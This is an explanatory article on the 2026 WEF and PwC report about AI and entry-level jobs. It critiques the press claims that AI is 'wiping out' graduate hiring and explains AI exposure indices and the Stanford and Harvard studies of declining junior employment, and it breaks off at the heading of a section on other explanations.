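# The WEF and PwC warning that AI is cutting graduate hiring

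## What the report said and how the news reported it

The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work* (2026) is a report on how artificial intelligence affects people's first jobs. The Forum (WEF), the Swiss foundation that gathers political and business leaders in Davos every January, wrote it with the consultancy PwC. They published it on 22 June 2026, the day before the WEF's summer meeting, "Summer Davos", opened in the Chinese city of Dalian. Two weeks later, news outlets reported it as a warning that AI is cutting graduate hiring and that companies may run short of leaders and specialists as a result.

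An entry-level job is open to people with little or no experience in the occupation. Graduate hiring, the recruitment of people who have recently finished a degree, is one part of entry-level hiring. A beginner in an accounts department does a lot of routine checking and so learns how the books work, which is knowledge the firm will need in ten years. Generative AI, which writes text and code on request, can do much of the checking. If firms hire fewer beginners for that reason, fewer people will learn the work, and firms may not notice the loss until they look for someone to promote.

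Dani Oh's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* (IBTimes UK, 6 July 2026) put this worry in familiar terms. The headline adds that, according to the WEF, the problem is bigger than it looks. The summary shown in search results cites the WEF and PwC for the claims that AI "is reducing graduate hiring" and that companies risk losing the leaders and specialists they will need. The text that the page's sharing buttons add to a reader's post is stronger: "WEF Warns AI Is Erasing Entry-Level Jobs Faster Than Expected".

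June coverage of the report had been calmer, describing changing work rather than the vanishing work of the July stories. Xinhua's *Summer Davos weighs future of work as AI redraws career map* (2026), reported from Dalian, repeated the report's point that AI has a more visible impact on younger workers. It also quoted the Oxford economist Carl-Benedikt Frey, who said AI is not so far having a major impact on the labour market as a whole. In Cyprus, Politis' *AI Is Reshaping Jobs Worldwide* also described changing skills and career paths.

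### The two publishers and their interests

The WEF is a non-profit body funded largely by fees from big companies. PwC is a network of accounting and consulting firms, one of the "Big Four" that audit most of the world's large corporations. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on workforces and AI. *AI and the future of entry-level work* (Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert, 2026), which presents the report on PwC's site, ends with an invitation to visit the firm's workforce business. The two publishers are also less separate than the report's cover suggests. The PwC page lists Oliver Humphries as a workforce analytics manager at the firm, while the byline of his WEF article, *AI and entry-level jobs*, describes him as a project fellow of the Forum.

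PwC is also a large recruiter of graduates, and it has recently hired fewer of them. Mousicos (2025) reported the cut at PwC's British firm in September 2025, in *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*. According to the news digest Briefly, the intake fell from 1,500 to 1,300, about 13%. Marco Amitrano, who heads the British firm, named AI as one reason, along with volatile markets and general pressure on graduate intakes. An outsider cannot tell how many of the 200 job cuts were due to AI, and PwC may well be unable to either. The debate over the whole labour market involves much the same difficulty in separating the effect of AI from other causes.

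These interests bear on the report's emphasis, though they do not make its figures wrong. Peter Brown, PwC's global workforce leader and a co-author of the report, tells employers that gains from AI go to organisations that adopt it deliberately and keep investing in junior staff. PwC sells help with that, so it has reason to favour the message, and the claim needs outside evidence. The same caution applies to *AI is transforming entry-level work* (Beatove Moreale and Leliaert, 2026), the WEF's article introducing the report, because Myriam Beatove Moreale is head of human resources at the staffing company Randstad. She and Isabelle Leliaert do acknowledge that there is still no established playbook for redesigning work.

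### What the report rests on

The partners launched the project's first briefing, PwC's *How AI is changing early careers* (2026), at the Davos meeting in January. It drew on a "global dialogue" among more than 200 leaders and experts and on a survey of 9,394 entry-level workers in 48 economies. The June report adds interviews with senior leaders and PwC's analysis of job advertisements.

A dialogue among leaders and experts is a good guide to what such people worry about, but a poor one to how many firms have acted on the worry. The survey reached only people who already had an entry-level job, so it missed anyone whom AI had kept out of one. The interviews cover only companies that agreed to talk. A job advertisement is a published vacancy, which may lead to one hire, several or none. None of these sources could show by itself that AI has reduced the number of juniors firms hire. The report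 has to rely on other people's research for that, and the best-known number in the press coverage, a 16% fall among young Americans, comes from economists at Stanford University.

The WEF and PwC arrange the material under four headings, which they call dimensions.

- *Job access* concerns the ways into work: whether there are enough entry routes and who can use them.
- *Job design* concerns what juniors do all day once AI has changed the tasks and the order in which people do them.
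- *Talent pipelines* concerns the flow of people from a first job to specialist, manager or leader.
- *Education system alignment* concerns whether schools, colleges and universities can keep up with the skills that employers ask for.

The four are easier to understand as stages in one person's life. A student leaves college with certain skills, looks for a way in, does the work of a first job, and after some years may or may not be ready to run something. Problems at any stage affect the later ones. On the WEF podcast *Meet the Leader*, the interviewer, Kateryna Gordiychuk, asked Brown about a finding from the report that concerns the move from the first stage to the second. Of the employers surveyed, 81% said they prioritised applied experience and 34% said they prioritised degrees. She asked whether this was a catch-22 for graduates, who need a job to get the experience that gets them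 a job. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Brown called the dilemma understandable and said there should be more routes in, including apprenticeships.

The report's first finding concerns hiring, and the next part of this section compares it with the headline. Humphries, Brown and Plasschaert also give several other main figures. More than 500 million people aged 15 to 24 are in the world's labour force. Among young workers, 37% are in occupations with medium to high exposure to "AI-driven task change". Among entry-level workers, 45% report spending more time working because of AI, and about 28% believe that half or fewer of their present skills will still be relevant in three years. Required skills are changing about 2.2 times as much in the most exposed quarter of entry-level occupations as in the least exposed quarter.

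The report's five headline figures cover how many young people work in jobs that AI is changing, and how those jobs are changing. None of them counts jobs lost or hires not made, so a reader who saw only these figures would have no reason to think the report had measured a fall in graduate recruitment.

### The headline and the first finding

The WEF and PwC write under their first finding that the slowdown in entry-level hiring is evident but that "AI's role remains contested". The July summary does not separate the slowdown from the claim that AI caused it.

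A year before the report, Jake Finney, a senior economist at PwC's British firm, wrote in its *Youth Employment Index 2025* (2025) that it was too early to blame AI for rising youth unemployment, though "cracks are starting to show". On 18 June 2026, four days before the report came out, Fortune (2026) covered PwC's analysis of job advertisements. Early-career postings had risen since 2018, and the article focused on how the jobs had become more demanding.

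Brown went further in the podcast. Its host, Linda Lacina, said he would explain why the most dire headlines about new workers "aren't really taking shape". He said such headlines are easy to write and that the evidence sometimes doesn't support them. He said many of the organisations interviewed for the report were increasing their entry-level hiring. One was hiring 25% more juniors because it would otherwise have no leaders in five or ten years. A large technology company still taught its new programmers to code by hand before letting them use AI, because it wanted people who could judge the AI's output.

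Brown, who co-wrote the report, gave the interview in Dalian in June, before the IBTimes UK article existed. He could not have been disowning its headline, even though the episode came out in July. He also gave little evidence that companies are hiring more juniors. Within a few sentences, his "many cases" became "a couple of organizations", and companies that agree to describe their junior hiring to the WEF are presumably prouder of it than most. Even if two firms are hiring more, a hundred others could be hiring fewer. His remarks do show that he did not see the report as proof that AI is wiping out first jobs. He named the idea that AI automatically means job loss as one of the two biggest misconceptions about the subject.

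The report supports the press's warning about future leaders. Talent pipelines are one of its four dimensions, and Brown asked how firms would still have leaders coming through in "five, seven, 10 years' time". The idea was not new in June. In March the World Economic Forum (2026) had published an article arguing that cutting junior staff for short-term efficiency would weaken succession plans and stall the passing on of knowledge. It added that in some places juniors' work was moving up to managers who were already overstretched. Humphries devoted his article about the report to the greatest risk of eliminating entry-level jobs, and asked experts what it was. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Entry-Level Work*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP, says they used a staircase as a comparison. The warning describes what would follow if companies cut entry-level jobs deeply, but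 it contains no estimate of how many are doing so or how large the later shortage would be.

The 37% also survives. IBTimes UK reported it correctly, as a share of young workers in occupations facing changes to their tasks.

Oh wrote that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was "down 16%" since late 2022. This was misleading because the 16% is a relative decline, meaning how far one group has fallen behind a comparison group. *It's time to address the looming crisis in entry-level work* (2026), in the Californian local paper HSJ Chronicle, had correctly described it that way in May. Employment itself fell by 6% in the most exposed occupations up to September 2025, according to the Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025).

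The Stanford result, even if correct, does not by itself support the central claim that AI is reducing graduate hiring. The study measures employment, which can fall because fewer people are hired or because more people leave. It sorts people by age, and many workers aged 22 to 25 have no degree. It covers only the United States, and the 16% figure applies to the occupations most exposed to AI, not to entry-level work in general. It may be possible to bridge each of these gaps, but the July summary ignored them all and presented the result as the WEF's own finding. Nothing in the report's findings or main figures supports the phrase "wiping out".

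The WEF's own publicity left room for Oh's misreading. Beatove Moreale and Leliaert open their article by stating that AI is already affecting how organisations hire, without mentioning that its role is disputed. The WEF's later wording is more exact. In a September roundup, *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026), Humphries and Adele Jacquard wrote that young workers "face a narrower path into employment" because entry-level roles are becoming more demanding. A narrower path can mean fewer jobs or the same number of jobs with stricter requirements, and the two call for different remedies.

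### How researchers measure exposure

Almost every number in this debate depends on AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or change an occupation's tasks. Exposure is judged by task because a whole occupation, such as accountancy, is too broad to assess, while it is possible to test whether AI can do a specific task, such as matching invoices to payments.

The method has four steps. A researcher first lists the tasks that make up each occupation. Each task then gets a score, for example from 0 (AI is no use) to 1 (AI could do the task alone), which may come from workers, experts, an AI model or a mixture of these. Next, the researcher combines the task scores into one score for the occupation, most simply by averaging them, and sets cutoffs that sort occupations into bands such as low, medium and high. Finally, the researcher uses employment statistics to calculate the share of the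 workforce in each band.

A hypothetical insurance clerk has four tasks: entering claims into a database, which scores 0.9; drafting standard letters, 0.7; calming angry customers on the telephone, 0.3; and inspecting a flooded kitchen with a senior colleague, 0.1. The plain average is 0.5. If the clerk spends half the time on data entry, a fifth each on letters and telephone calls, and a tenth on inspections, the time-weighted average for the same job is 0.66.

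In an invented town with 1,000 young workers, 250 are clerks like this one, with the plain score of 0.5, and 120 are junior programmers, who score 0.7. The other 630 work in shops, on farms and on building sites, and all score below 0.4. If medium exposure begins at 0.4, 37% of the town's young workers have medium to high exposure. If it begins at 0.6, only the programmers count and the figure is 12%, even though nobody has gained or lost a job.

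An average can also hide how the scores differ between tasks. An occupation whose four tasks all score 0.5 has the same average as the clerk's. AI might take over the clerk's typing and leave the telephone and the flooded kitchens, so the job would change but still exist. In the other occupation, AI would help somewhat with every task, and it is hard to guess how an employer would respond.

The main reference for worldwide comparisons is an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, and the Polish research institute NASK. It covers nearly 30,000 occupational tasks and combines expert judgement with scoring by AI, according to an ILO announcement reprinted by the trade platform eTrade for all. It also draws on Polish labour data and surveys of workers, according to Párraga Pérez (2025) in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational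 Exposure*, a summary for the European Union's digital skills platform. A chart by the lead author, Gmyrek, in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI* sorts tasks into four bands, from very low to high, and occupations into six: not exposed, minimally exposed, and four rising "gradients" of exposure. The gradients separate jobs that AI might automate entirely from those in which it is likelier to replace only some tasks. Few jobs are of the first kind. UN News (2025) quotes the ILO study's conclusion that "transformation of jobs is the most likely impact".

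The economists Felten, Raj and Seamans built their index differently. It measures how far the things AI can do overlap with the abilities an occupation requires, and EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) uses it for the United States. Two well-made indices can therefore disagree about the same job, so a percentage means little without the name of its index and its cut-offs.

### What the 37% means

In a labour force of 500 million, 37% would be about 185 million young people, or somewhat fewer, since a labour force includes people who are looking for work. Other counts are much smaller. Párraga Pérez reports that on the ILO's index about 25% of all workers worldwide are in jobs with any exposure, and 3.3% are in the highest category. HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption* reported that in August 2026 the ILO estimated that 6.1% of the jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 were in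 highly exposed occupations. The ILO's accompanying figures imply that this is about 56 million jobs, less than a third of 185 million, even though the age group is wider.

The difference between 37% and 25% more likely comes from what is counted, as in the invented town, than from young workers being much more exposed than older ones. The WEF and PwC count everyone from medium exposure upwards, and they count exposure to *change* in tasks, which covers far more jobs than the risk of automation does. The ILO's work on South-East Asia, which eTrade for all also reprinted, found broadly similar levels of exposure among workers aged 15 to 24 and adult workers in that region. The WEF and PwC figure is legitimate on its own terms, but it is misleading beside the word "wiping", because readers then give it a meaning that fits only the 3.3%, or at most the 6.1%.

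The 37% is also an average across very different places. According to Xinhua, the report found the highest exposure in financial services and in information and communication, where the work consists largely of text, figures and code. Rich countries have more office work and so more exposure. The International Monetary Fund, using its own wider definition, puts the exposed share of employment at around 40% worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, according to *The First-Rung Problem* (2026). UN News reports that in high-income countries the jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 9.6% of women's employment, nearly three times the share for men, because so many women do clerical work. The 37% is therefore almost irrelevant to a young man on a farm in a poor country, but it does matter to a young woman starting in a bank's back office in London.

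Exposure scores measure what AI could do with a task, so they don't forecast job losses. Job losses also depend on whether employers buy the software, trust it and reorganise the office around it, and on how customers respond if the service gets cheaper. A firm that can handle claims at half the cost may handle more of them and keep its clerks. Every such index also takes today's list of tasks as fixed. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* treats this as the foundational limitation, because past waves of technology mostly rearranged how people worked rather than replacing one task at a time. *The First-Rung Problem* raises concerns about junior jobs but accepts the point, treating exposure estimates only as "useful pressure maps".

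The evidence so far from exposed occupations mostly fits that reading. In South-East Asia, employment in highly exposed occupations has continued to grow, and office staff still make limited use of generative AI despite their high exposure scores. In the United States, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) compared five groups of workers, from least to most exposed, and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed.

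Even the ILO's most alarming statement about young people is hypothetical. Sukti Dasgupta, who directs the ILO's department for employment and skills, told reporters that if 10% of the exposed jobs disappeared, 5.6 million young people would face unemployment, a change of occupation or an exit from the labour market. To Vima kept the "if" when it quoted her. The ILO chose 10% as a round number to show the scale, not as an estimate.

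The American comparison has a weakness, however, because it pools workers of all ages. If companies were keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners, unemployment in the exposed occupations as a whole might barely change, even as 23-year-olds struggled to get hired. Researchers can use exposure scores to choose which occupations to examine, but to detect this pattern they also need records of who holds the jobs, by age, before and after the new tools arrived.

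## Studies that link AI to fewer junior hires

Most researchers who have tracked employment by age or seniority start from similar ideas about how AI would change a firm's staffing, and they use those ideas to decide where to look for effects.

Junior office workers do a lot of dull work that still takes some thought, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, give these as examples of tasks that generative AI is especially likely to affect. As people gain experience, they move on to harder problems or to managing others, where AI is less of a substitute. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, explains the difference in terms of knowledge. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals,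 and AI can reproduce much of it. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how to tell that a client is about to leave.

An employer that needs less junior work can leave posts unfilled instead of dismissing anyone. This is cheaper and less painful than redundancies, and the people it harms don't yet work there, so they can't complain. Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, a quarter of whom leave or win promotion each year, and it normally hires 25 to replace them. If it hires only 15, it has 90 juniors after a year, so a 40% cut in hiring has reduced the number of juniors by only 10%. If the firm keeps hiring 15 a year, the number gradually falls towards 60, where the quarter who leave each year equal the 15 who arrive. A study of headcounts will therefore understate a cut in hiring at first.

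### How AI can help juniors and still reduce demand for them

The link between AI and fewer junior hires is puzzling because experiments generally find that AI helps the least experienced workers most. In one study of customer support that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, AI assistance raised productivity by roughly 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. If AI makes juniors more useful, one might expect firms to want more of them.

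Hosseini and Lichtinger resolve the puzzle with a model in which a firm's tasks run from simple to complex, with juniors doing those below a certain point and seniors doing the rest. AI changes the demand for juniors in three ways. It takes over the simplest tasks (displacement), makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep (the productivity effect), and lets them take on some work that used to need a senior (reallocation).

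A small invented firm shows how these effects add up. It has ten tasks, each of which keeps one person busy, and juniors do six of them. AI takes over two, which leaves work for four juniors. Those four become 25% faster, so the firm needs only 3.2 of them. Juniors then take over one of the seniors' tasks, which raises the number to 4.2. Demand for juniors has fallen by 30%, even though each one is more productive. An experiment that gives everyone the same task with and without AI would measure the 25% speedup, but not the tasks that moved from juniors to AI or from seniors to juniors.

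In the model, the junior labour needed for a surviving task is multiplied by ρ(1 + δ)^(σ − 1). The juniors' gain in productivity is δ, which is 0.25 in the example. The elasticity σ measures how easily the firm can replace the output of one task with more of another, and ρ, which is never above 1, reflects the fall in the firm's overall costs. The example assumes that the firm needs its tasks in a fixed mix, as a lawsuit needs both research and a court appearance. In that case σ = 0 and ρ = 1, so the task needs 1/1.25, or 0.8, times as much junior labour. If σ is above 1, the firm can make more use of the tasks at which juniors have become more productive, and demand for juniors on these tasks may rise.

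The model holds the firm's output fixed. This matters a good deal because if cheaper work brings in more customers, the firm may need as many juniors as before. Finding out whether that happens requires data.

If this mechanism is at work, the shortfall should come from fewer people being hired rather than more people leaving. It should be largest among young workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, with little or no fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. This last prediction is the most useful because other causes, such as a slump in demand for software, would presumably hurt programmers of all ages.

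### The Stanford payroll study

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms employing over 26 million people. It follows a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes only full-time workers under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. In the 2025 versions, 250,000 to 350,000 of the workers were aged 22 to 25. The US government's monthly household survey reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young accountants or young programmers separately.

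The study defines early-career workers by age alone, as those aged 22 to 25, and compares them with five older groups. This definition includes a 24-year-old who manages a team but not a 40-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer.

The economists matched ADP's job titles to official occupations and gave each occupation an exposure score from earlier research by Eloundou and colleagues. That research had GPT-4 rate how far language models could help with each task, then checked the ratings against human ones. The economists sorted the occupations into five bands. The least exposed band includes cleaners, warehouse labourers and home health aides, and the most exposed includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers. The most exposed band also includes chief executives, its largest occupation under ADP's classification, though nobody has suggested that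 AI is replacing them.

Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed band, so the economists found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed bands, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same two exposed bands grew by about 10%. Those two bands held 57% of the young workers at the start, so the losses slightly outweighed the gains, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%.

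The results for individual occupations mostly follow their order of exposure to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak, while employment of older developers had continued to grow. Customer service showed a similar split. Employment of young marketing and sales managers, who are somewhat less exposed, fell by less. The number of young production supervisors grew, but more slowly than the number over 35, and stock clerks showed no clear difference by age. Among health aides, the least exposed of these groups, employment grew faster for young workers than for older ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main results monthly on its *Canaries dashboard*.

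The pattern has exceptions. In the 2026 data, about 30% of the most exposed occupations employed more young people than in November 2022, and about 40% of the least exposed ones did not.

The 2026 version also tests directly whether the gap comes from hiring. The economists counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where he or she had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from a firm. Both have become rarer at all ages since 2022. Among young people, separation rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so dismissals can't explain the gap. Hiring rates for the two groups did diverge, as the mechanism predicts. This result supports the claim about graduate hiring better than the headline figure does, because it measures hiring.

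Base salaries have hardly changed, and the economists found little difference in them by age or exposure to AI. Their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

### Where AI replaces tasks and where it assists

An exposure score doesn't measure whether people use AI to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen therefore used the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by the kind of work involved. A request to format a document counts as automation, while drafting a marketing plan with Claude and improving it over several rounds counts as augmentation, which the economists now call complementary use.

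A single regression included automation, complementary use and total use, so each estimate holds the other two constant. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use had no clear relation to employment among young people and a small positive relation among workers aged 41 to 49. Newer data from the index gave much the same results.

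I would not expect a general slump in office work to sort occupations this way. The authors call the age pattern their most direct evidence about the mechanism.

The classification is limited, though, because it reflects what users of one AI product ask for, Claude itself did the sorting, and heavy automation tends to go with heavy use overall.

### What "down 16%" means

The study's best-known number is a relative decline, which measures how far employment in exposed jobs fell behind employment in a comparison group. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and a few years later the exposed jobs have 94 and the comparison group has 112. Employment in the exposed jobs fell by 6%, but it is 16% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the comparison group (94 divided by 112 is 0.84).

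A 16% relative decline doesn't show how many jobs were lost. The figure would be 16% if the exposed group had grown from 100 to 105 while the other grew from 100 to 125, although employment rose in both. It would also be 16% if the exposed group had fallen from 100 to 84 while the other stayed the same. Most people who read "down 16%" will picture the second case, with 16 of every 100 jobs gone. The actual loss was six of every 100, so the phrase makes it look nearly three times as large.

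IBTimes UK made this mistake with "down 16%" in July 2026, but LeadDev's *Young devs see steepest job losses in AI-exposed roles, Stanford study finds* (2025) had already made it a day after the study first came out. It reported that workers aged 22 to 25 had suffered "a decline in employment of 13%", leaving out the word "relative" and also the restriction to the most exposed occupations.

The estimate has changed with each version of the study, and so has the method behind it.

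| Version | Data up to | Headline relative decline | Comparison | Actual change in exposed jobs, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed bands, within firms | −6% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed bands, within firms | −6% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Top two bands and lower three, no firm controls | −11% |

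The 13% in the August 2025 version and the 16% in November came from a regression that controls for shocks to each firm. A retailer, for example, might employ young programmers at head office and young packers in its warehouse. If sales collapse and it cuts all hiring by the same proportion, the regression attributes the cut to the retailer's troubles and not to AI. Only a difference in growth between the programmers and the packers, in the same firm and the same month, counts towards the estimate. This rules out many other explanations, such as exposed young people happening to work for firms in trouble, but it can't separate the effect of AI from a shock that hits programmers at every firm.

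Both headline figures seem to overstate the decline slightly. The November version also gives its estimate as 15 log points, a logarithmic measure of the gap. That puts the exposed group about 14% behind the comparison group, or the comparison group 16% ahead of the exposed group. The August version's 12 log points put the exposed group 11% behind, or the comparison group 13% ahead. Both headlines seem to use the larger number, so the most quoted statistic in this debate is probably about two percentage points too high. The difference is too small to change anyone's view of AI.

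The 19% comes from a simpler calculation. Employment in the exposed bands fell from 100 to 89 while employment in the others rose from 100 to 110, and 89 divided by 110 is 0.81. This measures something different from the 13% and 16%, so the three figures don't show a steady three-point rise. By the simpler method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in a year, not the six points between 13% and 19%.

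In an appendix to the 2026 version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen applied their original, stricter rules to the new data. The gap for the most exposed band fell from 11.7 log points to 5.3 and was no longer statistically significant, while the gap for the second most exposed band rose slightly, to 12.8. The economists had since improved how they match jobs to occupations and filled in many missing job codes, and the estimate proved sensitive to those changes. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The headline figure of 19% does not reflect the fall in the stricter estimate for the most exposed jobs.

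### How well the Stanford result holds up

The gap remains when the economists leave out computer occupations or technology firms, use other exposure scores, or adjust for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed band grew about 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed band. With the education adjustment, the difference was 9 points and only weakly significant. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the difference fell from 19 points to 6 and was not significant.

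It is unclear whether the study should adjust for education, because exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs. In the least exposed band, graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation. If AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and the larger, unadjusted estimate exaggerates AI's role. The economists treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. In occupations with few graduates, the most exposed jobs also lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, which supports the economists' argument.

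Another concern is that ADP's clients are not representative of American employers. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and very few firms with under ten employees. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed bands was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was about 2 points and not clearly different from zero.

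The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than the others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this difference, but not most of it. The evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring is therefore fairly good for banks and software companies, but much weaker for the American labour market as a whole.

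### The Harvard study of firms that adopt AI

The Stanford data do not show which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger, both at Harvard, examined employers' use of AI directly. They used LinkedIn profiles, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms between 2015 and 2025. The figure of 62 million often given for the study comes from an earlier version, whose abstract is on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar page for *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025).

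The study counts workers as junior if Revelio places their position in the lowest two of seven seniority levels, based on job title, work history and age. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work or run it there. The study used a language model to exclude advertisements that merely mentioned AI. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters. They made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs, so the average adopter was roughly five times the size of the average non-adopter.

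The main comparison is a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in junior employment at other firms from the change at firms that adopted AI. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups from 2015 to 2022. Adopters fell behind from the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters their junior employment was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015, with no break in the trend.

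Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm, and again found a drop of roughly 9%. Among juniors at adopting firms, those in highly exposed occupations did about 7% worse than those in occupations with low exposure. As in the payroll data, the cause was mainly reduced hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

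The study also found that after 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' job advertisements for juniors but not in those for seniors, as would be expected if AI were displacing juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks, the only effect in their model that would raise demand for juniors.

The decline starts in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, which would make sense if hiring people and later dismissing them is costly. They can't test this directly. If they are right, part of the decline may reverse as firms that overestimated AI hire more juniors again. A separate analysis, which tracks each firm before and after its first integrator advertisement, fits better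 with a direct effect. It shows no difference in the two years before adoption, a decline starting about two quarters after it, and a fall of 8% after two years.

However, firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do differ from those that don't. Hosseini and Lichtinger controlled for trends in each industry and checked whether juniors at adopters respond differently to changes in monetary policy, and the result held in both cases. A change of strategy could still lead a company both to advertise for an AI integrator and to hire fewer juniors, without one causing the other. The study also counts firms that have never advertised for an integrator as non-adopters, even though staff at many of them use AI every day, which probably makes the measured gap too small.

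### Evidence from Britain and other countries

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, has studied the British labour market using job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that he examines both occupations and firms. He compares firms by how exposed their workforces are to AI, whereas the Harvard study compares them by whether they have visibly adopted it. According to PoliticsHome, highly exposed firms reduced total employment by 4.5% on average after ChatGPT's release, and junior positions by 5.8%.

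PoliticsHome adds that almost all of the effect fell on junior positions. The two percentages alone don't quite support that, because juniors would have to make up more than three-quarters of the staff to have borne the whole loss. The figures may well come from separate estimates that can't be combined this way. They still point in the same direction as the American results, despite the differences in employment law between the two countries.

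Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey have since compared hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks open to automation. It also says that two equally exposed jobs can fare quite differently, depending on which of their tasks AI can do. The 6.1% figure measures advertisements rather than hires and isn't specific to juniors, so it is weaker evidence about graduate recruitment than its size might suggest.

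A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, also from 2026, is closer to the Stanford study in design. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while that of workers over 50 has risen slightly. The study is a useful check because it uses official Swedish registers, so its sample doesn't depend on which employers are ADP clients. The drop matters to young Swedes looking for work, but it is about a third of the 16% that made the news.

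In the United States, the 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reports that Tucker's 2026 working paper for the Census Bureau used government records and found less entry into early-career roles. The raw patterns in Tucker's paper by age and by industry exposure agree with the payroll data. Crane and Soto studied only programmers, of all ages, and found that their employment has grown about 3 percentage points more slowly since ChatGPT, after allowing for the industries they work in.

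Other researchers have found little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to employment records and found minimal effects on entry-level earnings or hours, despite rapid adoption. In March 2026, Anthropic published Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI*, which proposes a new measure of those impacts. The Stanford economists list it with Tucker's paper, the Danish study and a dozen others in a literature they describe as "finding a range of results".

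### What the comparisons can identify

The main results all measure differences between groups, not the total number of jobs lost. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. If junior employment is 9% lower at firms that adopted AI relative to other firms, it may have fallen by 9% at the adopters while staying flat elsewhere, or stayed flat at the adopters while growing by 10% elsewhere.

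People who move between the groups make this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 young people in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 60 who would have become junior accountants become nursing assistants instead. Exposed jobs now have 940 people and the others have 1,060, a relative decline of 11%, although employment in exposed jobs fell only 6% and total employment didn't change. The 60 count twice, as a loss in one group and a gain in the other. Something like this may explain part of the Stanford result, given how little total employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen. Comparisons between firms have the same problem if the juniors whom AI adopters turn away find work at smaller companies.

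The gap between the groups can also understate AI's effect. If AI has reduced junior hiring in the comparison group too, the gap leaves out the reduction that both groups share.

Each design rules out a different alternative cause. The within-firm regression excludes trouble at particular employers, the comparison with older workers excludes a slump that hits everyone in an occupation, and the dates in the Harvard study tie the decline to firms that advertised for AI specialists. Any rival explanation therefore has to account for why hiring fell more for the young than the old, more in exposed jobs than in others, and more sharply at firms investing in AI. That is hard to do, but AI isn't the only thing that has changed for young office workers since 2020.

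## Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

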